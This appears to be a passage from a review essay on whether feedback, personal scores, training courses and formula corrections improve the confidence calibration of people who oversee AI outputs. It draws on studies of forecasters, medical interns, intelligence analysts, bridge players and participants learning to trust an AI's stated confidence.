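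The scores came from the Practical scoring rule, which Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, designed for a training app called Calibrate Your Judgment. Greenberg thought that standard scores were confusing for learners. A Brier score goes down as performance improves, and some other rules award points for wrong answers. Under the Practical rule, a right answer never loses points, a wrong one never gains any, and a pure guess gets zero. For a question with two options and a stated confidence of *p*, the app's settings give

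$$\text{score} = \frac{10}{\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.5} \times \begin{cases} \ln p - \ln 0.5 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \ln (1-p) - \ln 0.5 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The 0.5 is the chance of guessing correctly. The 0.99 is the highest confidence the app allows, and the 10 is the most points one answer can earn.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
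| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| 75% | +5.9 | −10.1 |
| 90% | +8.6 | −23.6 |
| 99% | +10.0 | −57.3 |

The scoring rule is proper, meaning that people maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an answer is 75% likely to be right can expect to gain 1.9 points by reporting 75%, gain 0.6 by reporting 90%, or lose 6.8 by reporting 99%. Greenberg set the cap at 99% partly because learning to be calibrated about one-in-a-thousand events would take an unrealistic amount of practice. This is a drawback for overseers of highly accurate systems, who may need to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

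Greenberg also hoped that an instant gain or loss would speed up learning, as immediate rewards do in animals. Martin and Mandel's results count against this. One reason may be that the score for a single answer depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, and participants who received ordinary outcome feedback already knew both. The only new information about calibration was the figure at the end of each block.

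In Martin and Mandel's experiments, participants with a more open-minded thinking style, meaning they were more willing to consider evidence against their own views, were better calibrated. But they did not improve more than other participants from block to block.

### When accuracy improves and confidence lags behind

Feedback can also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy by making people better at the task. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 medical interns in the Netherlands, of whom 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays by choosing from five options and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. One group received no feedback. A second group learned whether each diagnosis was right. Staal and colleagues call this performance feedback, but Stone and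 Opel would call it outcome feedback. The third group saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognize it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

| On the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Correct diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (0–10) | 5.74 | 6.38 | 6.39 |

If a confidence rating of 6.4 means 64%, the interns without feedback were about 8 points overconfident, while those who learned only whether they were right were about 1 point underconfident. But nearly all of the change came from accuracy, which rose by 16 to 19 points, while confidence rose by about 6. Staal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the interns got better at estimating their confidence.

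The study measured calibration with R², which shows how closely confidence and accuracy vary together. R² was 0.05 without feedback, and 0.12 and 0.19 in the two feedback groups. This measure differs from calibration in the usual sense, because R² would be perfect even if every intern were overconfident by exactly 20 percentage points. R² did not improve on the difficult X-rays, although the test contained only two.

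The interns' gains resemble those of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, who fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, while their confidence barely changed. The interns' trial is much better evidence that outcomes can teach people to do the task, because it had a comparison group and the programmers' study did not. X-rays have visible features to learn from, and the interns had few possible diagnoses to tell apart. Overseers would probably benefit in the same way if an AI's mistakes followed recognizable patterns.

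### Why the results differ

The early successes had a human trainer and Martin and Mandel's failed attempt did not, but a trainer may not be essential. Stone and colleagues lowered people's confidence without one, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found some benefit from an app. Perhaps people need advice, whoever or whatever gives it, because with only a figure for their overconfidence they have to work out for themselves what to change. Stone and Opel's students were told to avoid extreme probabilities, and had to repeat the main advice in their own words.

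Citing the importance of advice, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* that the few methods that reduced overconfidence may only have given people hints about how to change their numbers, without improving their sense of how much they knew. This fits Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up, in which the trained group was not very sensitive to difficulty, and Stone and Opel's study, in which students moved away from 0% and 100%. An organization that only wants better numbers could use a log-odds correction curve instead.

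The amount of practice explains less. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered 2,200 questions, but almost all their improvement came immediately after the first 200, and the football forecasters trained for less than half an hour. The successful in-person experiments did base each summary on many answers, 200 in one case and 100 in the other. Feedback based on much shorter records would mostly reflect luck, and people would have good reason to ignore it.

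The type of question might be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. People may have an unusually good sense of how little they know about city populations. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian analysts similar true-or-false questions before and after a commercial course. The analysts were underconfident before the course and even more so afterwards. But population questions also made up more than half of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up test, in which 11 of the 12 untrained participants were overconfident.

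Starting bias explains more of the results. Nearly every kind of calibration training lowers people's confidence, which helps those who are very overconfident and harms those who aren't. Stone and Opel's feedback cut overconfidence from 18.8 points to 10.6 on the hard slides, but turned slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence on the easy ones. Stone and Opel also describe two experiments in which outcome feedback moved confidence in opposite directions, and suggest that the effect depends on how accurately the feedback shows people their own performance. Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and those who saw how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on later questions. When Stankov and Crawford gave outcome feedback on a vocabulary test, overconfidence rose, presumably because participants came to think they were doing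 better than they were. According to Staal and colleagues, *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on difficult medical cases did not improve calibration and that participants became underconfident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained only 24 people across their two experiments, and Stone and Opel had 84 participants in three groups, compared with 1,481 in Martin and Mandel's study. Small experiments tend to reach statistical significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, so the true benefit of a personal score is probably smaller than the early results suggest. Martin and Mandel's study doesn't show that the benefit is zero, because it tested only one form of feedback on one kind of question.

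None of these participants was checking the work of an AI system. The results apply best to an overseer who makes many similar judgments, is clearly overconfident, and eventually learns the right answers. A personal score would be much less useful to someone who reviews a few long and varied tasks each week, since the record would take months to build and would mix very different kinds of work. Training failed to carry over to some tasks in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, so it would be safer to score overseers on the outputs they review than on trivia questions.

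Because of the hard-easy effect, a score can also go out of date when a company installs a more accurate model. The program would then have to start a new record, and someone would have to check another 100 outputs.

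## Training courses for forecasters and analysts

A personal score can show overseers that they are too confident, but not how to arrive at better probabilities. Training courses teach methods for doing that, usually with practice questions and scores. The strongest evidence comes from a forecasting tournament whose organizers randomly assigned volunteers to an online course of an hour or less. A study of Canadian intelligence analysts, who took a longer commercial course, raises doubts about what such training changes. Neither study tested people overseeing AI.

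### What courses add to scores

Courses often teach forecasters to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. In September 2011, participants in a forecasting tournament began estimating the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate for earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. An overseer could similarly start from the share of an agent's past database changes that contained a bug, then adjust for anything unusual about the latest change.

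Trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone on a forecasting question decided by an event on December 11, when a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. This result doesn't count against using base rates, because events with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time.

The analysts' course included the equivalent-bet test, a technique for putting a number on a feeling of confidence. Suppose an overseer is "90% sure" that a report contains no errors. The overseer imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. One bet pays if the report has no errors, and the other pays if a wheel with a 90% chance of winning comes up. Someone who prefers the wheel should lower the 90%, and someone who prefers to bet on the report should raise it, until the two bets seem equally good. The test can expose a number that the person doesn't really believe, but it can't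 correct a sincere mistake. For example, a programmer who has missed a bug could find the two bets equally good at 95% confidence that the code has no bugs.

A premortem might do more, because it prompts people to look for evidence. They assume that their answer is wrong, think of plausible reasons why, and then revise it. The programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues observed often looked for counterexamples only after they suspected an error. In a premortem, they would look for counterexamples even when the code seemed fine.

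Courses also provide repeated practice. The analysts' course had six tests, with a total of 100 true-or-false questions and 100 questions answered with a range, but the feedback after each test was based on only 10 or 20 answers of each kind. According to the course materials, participants were not yet calibrated if their expected score on 20 true-or-false questions differed from their actual score by more than two points. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% confident in every answer would fail that check about one time in five.

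### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research, sponsored a tournament in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. The project ran experiments on its volunteers, who had to have at least a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of tests to join.

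In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which combined three training options (none, a course on imagining scenarios, or a course on probability) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team). The probability course took about 45 minutes and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, and common mistakes such as overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers dropped the scenario course and randomly reassigned the people who had taken it.

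Both trained and untrained forecasters could see their Brier scores, so the experiment measured what a course adds to feedback. It cannot show whether the feedback itself helped.

The table gives average Brier scores for people working alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the doubled version of the score, in which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 on a question with two possible answers.

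| Forecasters working alone | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability course | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability course | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The 45-minute course produced modest but consistent gains. Over the project's four years, trained forecasters' average scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of untrained forecasters. Each year's forecasting lasted roughly eight to ten months, so the benefit lasted at least that long. The organizers revised the course between years, so the four results do not show that a single session works for four years.

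*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examines calibration over the competition's first three years, using almost half a million forecasts from 2,860 people. Confidence here means the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely.

| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
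| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone. Overconfidence fell by about as many points in teams, but that reduction was not statistically significant. In both cases, about two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and one-third from better accuracy.

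Even the untrained forecasters were unusually well calibrated, and it is unclear why. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback helped. But forecasters with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, which is hard to explain if feedback was steadily improving their calibration.

Training did not eliminate false certainty. Forecasters were 100% sure in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence. This drop appeared in both trained and untrained groups. Mellers and colleagues attribute it to a failure to update, because 100% forecasts made soon after a question opened were right only about 70% of the time. Overseers would face the same problem if they became certain about an agent's plan before seeing it carried out.

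The course may have improved discrimination more than calibration. Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters did better on both measures in each of the first two years, but the evidence was strong for discrimination (p < 0.001 in both years) and only just significant for calibration. Stone and Opel's students improved their discrimination after a lecture on art history, but not after seeing graphs of their own calibration. A lesson on base rates is like that lecture in one respect: it directs people to information about the event rather than to their own record.

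The researchers tested the course as a package, so it is unclear which parts worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts for which they reported comparing similar past events were more accurate than those for which they reported no principle, even after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. But forecasters chose which principles to use, so those who compared past events may have been better forecasters anyway.

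Unlike overseers, these volunteers chose their questions and could revise their forecasts for about three months on average. An overseer approving code may have ten minutes. The lesson on base rates probably applies best to oversight, as long as someone has recorded how often the AI fails at each kind of task.

### Analysts before and after a commercial course

Kelly and Mandel studied a three-to-four-hour course from the company Hubbard Decision Research. It combined the equivalent-bet test and the premortem with practice, scores and the correct answers. The 70 analysts who took the course had worked in intelligence for five years on average. They took one test about a week before the course and another about two days after.

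Each test had 20 true-or-false questions about which of two urban areas had more people, and analysts rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Another 20 questions asked for a range that the analyst was 90% sure contained an area's population. A well-calibrated analyst's ranges would contain the true figure 90% of the time.

The averages that Kelly and Mandel report imply that the analysts' ranges contained the true figure roughly 40% of the time before the course and 70% afterwards. The gap between that proportion and 90% shrank by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05), but the analysts were still overconfident.

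This gain is easy to achieve, because anyone can be right more often by giving wider ranges. Kelly and Mandel's measure counts a range as correct if it contains the answer, even if the range is too wide to be useful. For example, "between one thousand and one billion people" would be correct for the population of almost any city. The course materials told participants to start with extremely wide ranges and then narrow them.

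On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it (d = 0.37). Their overall calibration also got slightly worse, though not statistically significantly. Over the two tests, they answered about 78% of these questions correctly, with an average confidence of about 66%.

The study had no control group, so something other than the course could have changed the results. Kelly and Mandel used data from an earlier experiment to match the two sets of questions for difficulty. The analysts still got 80% of the true-or-false questions right before the course and 76% after it, so the second set may have been a little harder for them. Harder questions would explain some loss of confidence. But the analysts became more underconfident, which means their confidence fell by more than 4 percentage points. People's confidence usually changes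 less than their accuracy when questions get harder, so the course probably made them more cautious.

The training's content would explain why. Kelly and Mandel point out that it dealt much more with overconfidence than underconfidence, and that participants heard several times that most people are overconfident. In a premortem, analysts also consider only why an answer might be wrong. An analyst who is already too cautious would benefit more from thinking of reasons it might be right.

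Overseers could easily be too cautious for the same reasons as analysts. Earlier research that Kelly and Mandel cite found underconfidence in more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, and related work found it was greatest where analysts were probably under the most pressure to answer for their judgments. An overseer who is blamed for every bad approval but not for needless escalations has a similar incentive. This course could lead that overseer to send more good outputs for a second review.

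### Better self-knowledge or lower confidence

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered participants' confidence in all their judgments. The alternative is that calibration training teaches people to track their own accuracy, becoming more confident where they are usually right and less confident where they are usually wrong. The difference matters a lot for oversight because AI models keep improving. An overseer who can track accuracy will adjust to a better model, but one who has only learned to subtract 10 points from their confidence will become underconfident.

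The analysts' results suggest that the course lowered their confidence in general, because it fell on both tasks when it should have risen on one of them. Earlier findings fit this explanation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants adjusted to difficulty no better than untrained people, and Stone and Opel's students became slightly underconfident on easy slides.

Kelly and Mandel also found that an analyst's improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other (r = −0.06), which they take as further evidence against a general skill. This evidence is weak because, with 20 questions per test, luck alone typically moves a person's proportion correct by about 10 points, which could hide a real relationship. A general loss of confidence should also have produced a correlation between tasks, with the analysts who became most cautious on one becoming most cautious on the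 other, but none appeared (r = −0.10).

The Good Judgment Project offers some support for the other side. Training improved forecasters' discrimination, which lowering every forecast by the same amount cannot do, so they must have learned something more. But they may have only learned to forecast better, for instance by looking up base rates, and not to sense better when they were likely to be wrong. Their fall in confidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because they were overconfident to begin with and both explanations predict that training would make them less confident.

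A better experiment would test the same people on questions where they start out underconfident and questions where they start out overconfident. Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions during both training and testing. Here is a hypothetical example of what each explanation predicts:

| | Accuracy | Confidence before training | After a general cut of 8 points | After learning to track accuracy |
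|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 85% | 78% | 70% | 83% |
| Hard questions | 60% | 72% | 64% | 62% |

A rise in confidence on the easy questions would be the sign that the training worked. Testing only the hard questions would make the training look successful, because overconfidence would fall from 12 points to 4 after the general cut in confidence. Over both kinds of question, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would stay at 9.5 points.

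The experiment would need a randomly assigned control group that answered the same questions, because confidence and accuracy can change between two tests for reasons other than training. It should also measure whether trained people's confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. If confidence rose on easy questions, fell on hard ones, and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the control group, training would have taught a real skill. If confidence fell equally on easy and hard questions, an organization could get the same result by subtracting a fixed amount from untrained people's stated confidence.

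### Correcting the numbers by formula

Instead of training its overseers, an organization could correct the probabilities they state. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that a simple method works. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the method replaces each "70%" with 40%. This improves the forecaster's Brier score by exactly the calibration error. It leaves discrimination unchanged because the same days stay grouped together.

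That version requires knowing all the outcomes in advance. Foster and Hart's main result is that a program can achieve the same improvement in the long run using only past outcomes. For an overseer, it would work like this:

1. The overseer states a probability, say 90%.
2. The program finds all the earlier outputs that this overseer rated at 90% and whose correctness someone has since established.
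3. It calculates what share of them were correct, say 75%.
4. It passes 75% to the approval rule in place of 90%.
5. Once someone has established whether the new output was correct, the program adds it to the record.

The proof does not assume that the events follow a stable pattern. It holds even if an opponent chooses outcomes to make the program fail.

The method can help even when the record of past outcomes is short. Suppose an overseer's 90% ratings are right 75% of the time, and the outputs are independent. Compared with using the true rate, using 90% adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the expected Brier score. Using the average of *n* past outcomes adds 0.75 × 0.25 / *n* because of chance, which is smaller once *n* reaches nine. Proving that the overseer is overconfident would take far more judgments, but the correction can improve the expected score before then. If the overseer was already calibrated,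 the correction adds a little noise, which fades as the record grows.

Unlike the courses, a formula corrects underconfidence as easily as overconfidence. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, it rains on every odd day and never on even days, and a forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain on odd days and 25% on even days. The forecaster separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly but is very underconfident. The correction changes the forecasts to 100% and 0%.

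A good calibration score after correction is not evidence of the overseer's skill. If an overseer's ratings have no connection to which outputs are correct, the program will still make them well calibrated by turning every rating into roughly the AI's overall accuracy. A 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra shows that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes from the theorem that calibration alone cannot separate real expertise from uninformative procedures.

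A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) considers someone who acts on each forecast as if it were true. If the forecasts are calibrated, that person has no regret, meaning they could not have done better overall by consistently treating "75%" as some other number. This holds for any decision with bounded gains and losses. But the simple correction keeps its guarantee only for scoring rules that change smoothly with the forecast. A sharp approval threshold is not smooth, because moving from 79% to 81% turns an escalation into an approval. If the AI's error rate is stable, this hardly matters, since approving and escalating have about the same expected loss near the threshold. A stricter procedure that tracks the original and corrected forecasts together also covers sharp thresholds.

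The guarantee is also relative to the best fixed translation of the overseer's stated probabilities into actual ones. If the overseer's "90%" corresponded to a 75% chance with last year's model and corresponds to a 95% chance with this year's, no single translation suits both, so the record goes out of date as a personal score does.

A formula has a more basic limit for overseers who must act on their own judgment. It needs a stated number and a later step where the corrected number can be used. Someone watching an agent decides from moment to moment whether to intervene, and may never form an explicit probability. The programmers who missed silent defects had to decide when to stop testing. Lowering their confidence from 90% to 75% afterwards could have sent the code to a second reviewer, but it would not have led them to test a charge followed by an equal refund.

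Showing overseers the corrected number might help them learn, but it could also disrupt the correction. An overseer who sees that "90%" becomes 75% may start saying 75% for the same outputs. If earlier "75%" ratings in the program's record were right 65% of the time, the program will correct these outputs to 65% and underrate them until enough new outcomes have come in.

When an approval rule uses an overseer's stated probability, a formula can correct that probability for miscalibration, so training time is probably best spent on base rates and the AI's typical mistakes. Overseers who decide on the spot need to be well calibrated themselves. An organization should check whether they are overconfident before sending them on a course like the analysts'.

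## When feedback arrives and how often

An overseer may learn within seconds that a piece of code has failed a test, or months later that an approved contract had a flaw. Immediate feedback is appealing because people still remember what they thought and why. Researchers have compared frequent with infrequent feedback more often than immediate with delayed feedback, and neither faster nor more frequent feedback has clearly made people better calibrated.

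### Feedback after every judgment

In an experiment in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994), 20 students each judged 384 times which of two lines was nearer to or farther from a central marker. They stated their confidence each time, and half of the students then saw whether they had been right.

| | No feedback | Right or wrong, every time |
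|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 74.0% |
| Average confidence | 78.2% | 83.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Feedback significantly improved discrimination but not calibration (p > 0.12). This experiment is weak evidence that outcome feedback does not improve calibration, though Hegeman and colleagues cite it for that claim. With ten students per group, only a large effect would have been statistically significant, and the feedback group's calibration error was about a quarter lower.

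The better discrimination may come from repetition. The experiment used only six pairs of lines, so each student judged every pair 64 times and could learn which ones were hard. Students without feedback gave many low ratings to easy pairs they usually got right. An overseer who keeps seeing the same few kinds of output might learn the same way.

Feedback had nearly the opposite effect on people forecasting inflation. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) showed participants ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country. Participants forecast the next year's figure and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the truth. They did this for ten countries, then ten more. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, but nobody received feedback on the second ten. If feedback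 had only made people try harder, its benefit should have disappeared when the feedback stopped.

| | Feedback on the first ten | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First ten countries: confidence | 48.7% | 56.2% |
| First ten countries: overconfidence, in points | 24 | 29 |
| Second ten countries: confidence | 47.5% | 60.0% |
| Second ten countries: overconfidence, in points | 24 | 38 |

The benefit lasted into the second half, so the 46 people in the feedback group had learned something. Their overconfidence did not fall, but feedback seems to have prevented the increase among the other 41, who became more confident with practice but no more accurate. The same could happen to an overseer who approves outputs for months without hearing how they turned out.

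Even with feedback, the forecasters' Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount for easy and difficult countries. Niu and Harvey conclude that participants got a better idea of how often they were right on average, but not of which forecasts were likely to be wrong.

In their review of earlier experiments, Niu and Harvey found that outcome feedback tends to reduce bias in people's confidence when the questions are closely related. For example, feedback eliminated overconfidence when Winman and Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden, but Keren found no effect with unrelated general-knowledge questions. Outcome feedback did not help in Martin and Mandel's study, even though all the questions were about urban populations. When Subbotin asked people to compare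 the sizes of European capitals or countries, feedback reduced underconfidence on easy pairs but had no effect on overconfidence on difficult ones.

### Two rounds of feedback or ten

Niu and Harvey's second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often feedback came. Some participants saw the true figure after every country, others after every second or every fifth country. Others received summaries at the same intervals, such as being told that their last two forecasts had been 0.52 percentage points too high on average. The rest received no feedback.

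Feedback reduced overconfidence by about 4 points overall, but ten rounds worked no better than two. People who saw the true figure after every fifth country saw only two outcomes, far too few to show them how accurate they were. They probably learned only that the task was harder than it looked. If so, a warning beforehand might work just as well, and Niu and Harvey suggest testing advance guidance against feedback.

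Participants who received summaries were 5 points more overconfident than those who saw single outcomes. The summaries described errors in the inflation forecasts and did not mention confidence, so this result is not evidence against summaries of a person's calibration.

The content of feedback may matter more than its frequency. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, people practiced a visual task over eight sessions. One group received feedback on its accuracy, and the other on how well its confidence matched its accuracy. Both groups did about equally well at the task, but confidence became a better guide to accuracy only in the second group. The improvement carried over to new images and to a memory test. The researchers call this calibration, but they define it as the association between confidence and performance, which is closer to discrimination.

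Frequent feedback can also make training look more effective than it is. Niu and Harvey describe experiments on learning precise movements, in which people who received less frequent feedback did worse during practice but better on a later test without feedback. One proposed explanation is that people put in more effort when they get less help. Niu and Harvey found no such advantage from less frequent feedback in forecasting.

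A similar problem appears with confidence. In *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, the groups differed in how closely confidence matched accuracy in four of the six practice sessions, when feedback was on the screen, but not significantly on the test afterwards. The forecasters did keep their gains, but they took the second half of the test immediately after the first. To find out whether overseers have learned anything, an organization should therefore test them without feedback, preferably some weeks later.

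### Feedback that arrives days or months later

In Benson and Önkal's experiment, as Niu and Harvey describe it, one group forecast 55 college football games a week for four weeks and began each of the last three sessions with a list of the previous week's forecasts and scores. Bias in their confidence fell, but their calibration and Brier scores got worse. This group had no comparison group without outcome feedback, so the changes might have come from practice or from differences between the games. The experiment also had no group that received the same results sooner, so it cannot show how the delay affected the forecasts.

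Psychologists have tested whether delaying feedback affects how people correct factual mistakes. People are more likely to correct an error if they were very confident in it, and this effect was equally strong whether the right answer came immediately or several minutes later. This is mildly reassuring about short delays, but the research was about learning facts, and many overseers wait much longer than a few minutes for feedback.

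Long delays allow more hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one expected it all along. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

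Hindsight bias can hide overconfidence. Suppose an overseer gives ten outputs a 90% chance of being correct, and seven are correct. Months later, the overseer remembers saying 95% for those seven and 60% for the three failures. The remembered average is 84.5%, so the overseer seems overconfident by 14.5 percentage points instead of 20. The overseer also seems to have sensed which outputs were bad, although the original ratings were identical. Writing down each probability at the time prevents this, however late the outcome arrives.

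A written record cannot solve every problem caused by delayed feedback. An overseer who rates 20 outputs a week and waits three months for results will make about 260 judgments before getting any feedback. If the company replaces the AI model every six months, the first feedback will arrive when the model is already halfway through its period of use.

Delayed feedback is also likely to be selective, because customers report failures but rarely report successes. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* tested the effect of giving people mostly positive or mostly negative feedback. Their estimates of their own performance rose or fell sharply (d = 1.77), while their actual performance stayed the same. An overseer who hears only about mistakes could become underconfident in the same way. Feedback on a random sample of outputs avoids this bias too.

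Prompt and balanced feedback may not remove caution that comes from being responsible for others. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, 108 people learned after every choice whether they had been right, and saw a summary after every ten. They were still less confident when deciding for a group than for themselves, though about equally accurate. Overseers usually make decisions that affect other people, so they may have the same bias.

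### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed American programs and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities ("reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated). A popular explanation is that forecasters find out the next day whether it rained.

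But forecasters have advantages other than fast feedback. They state explicit probabilities, judge the same kind of event repeatedly, and can start from a statistical estimate. According to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965 and later added probabilities calculated by statistical methods. Murphy and Winkler's *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) describes an experiment on how such statistical guidance affects rain forecasts. Any of these advantages could explain forecasters' good calibration just as well as fast feedback does.

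A 1987 study by Gideon Keren found that expert bridge players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were not. In bridge, one pair commits to winning a certain number of rounds, and everyone at the table knows within minutes whether they succeeded. Amateurs see their results as quickly as experts do, so fast feedback alone cannot explain the experts' calibration.

*Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022), a replication with amateurs, supports the same conclusion. It collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 bridge players at tournaments in Warsaw. About 40% of contracts succeeded when players considered them impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% succeeded when players considered them certain or almost certain. Some players could win up to 200 złoty depending on their Brier scores, but they forecast no better than players whose prize did not depend on accuracy.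 The poor calibration is probably due in part to bridge players rarely putting a number on a contract's chances, so they see the outcome of every hand but have no stated probability to compare it with.

Making explicit predictions does not always improve calibration. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, had competitive players at a local bridge club predict their results before each session over two months. The players received accurate feedback on their predictions and remembered their past performance without bias, but they stayed overconfident, especially the weaker ones. They may have expected to do better next time.

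Chess players have even better information, because an official rating tracks their results for years. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 players who had competed in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, they thought their true ability was 89 points above their rating, though the top-rated players were calibrated. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they thought they deserved.

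The chess survey and Simons's study show that people can keep overrating their own skill despite a great deal of prompt, accurate feedback. This is only indirect evidence about overseers, because overrating one's skill is different from giving poor probabilities for particular events. The calibrated groups are mostly highly skilled people, and their skill may explain their calibration better than the speed of their feedback does. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the same outcomes after different delays.

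### Learning how far to trust one AI

Immediate feedback has worked well for the narrower task of learning what a particular AI's confidence means. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants watched colored dots move for one second. An AI then stated which color had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was correct. They did this 50 times, learning the answer immediately each time. Every color had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

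The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. The table shows its typical confidence in each version and how often participants judged it correctly.

| Version | AI's typical confidence when right | When wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
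| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of them, while still accepting 92% of the right ones. They had learned to require a higher stated confidence before accepting an answer.

The reversed signal was much harder to learn, because people had to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In this version, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. Li and Steyvers define failure as accuracy of no more than 60% over the last 20 trials.

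To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers use the log-odds curve to describe what a person believes about the AI. If the AI states confidence *c*, the person believes it is correct with probability *v*:

$$\text{logit}(v) = b + w \times \text{logit}(c)$$

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each answer, the person compares *v* with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and changes both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

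$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha (g - v) \qquad\quad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha (g - v) \times \text{logit}(c)$$

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn from rewards. The learning rate α controls how much one surprise changes a belief.

Li and Steyvers estimate that participants began with an average trust of 0.60 and sensitivity of 0.69. Suppose the learning rate is 0.18, an illustrative value from the middle of the range that the researchers assumed before fitting the model. The AI claims 90% confidence and turns out to be wrong:

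1. The logit of 90% is 2.197, so the person's belief in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, or a probability of 89.2%.
2. The AI was wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.892 = −0.892.
3. Trust falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439.
4. Sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.
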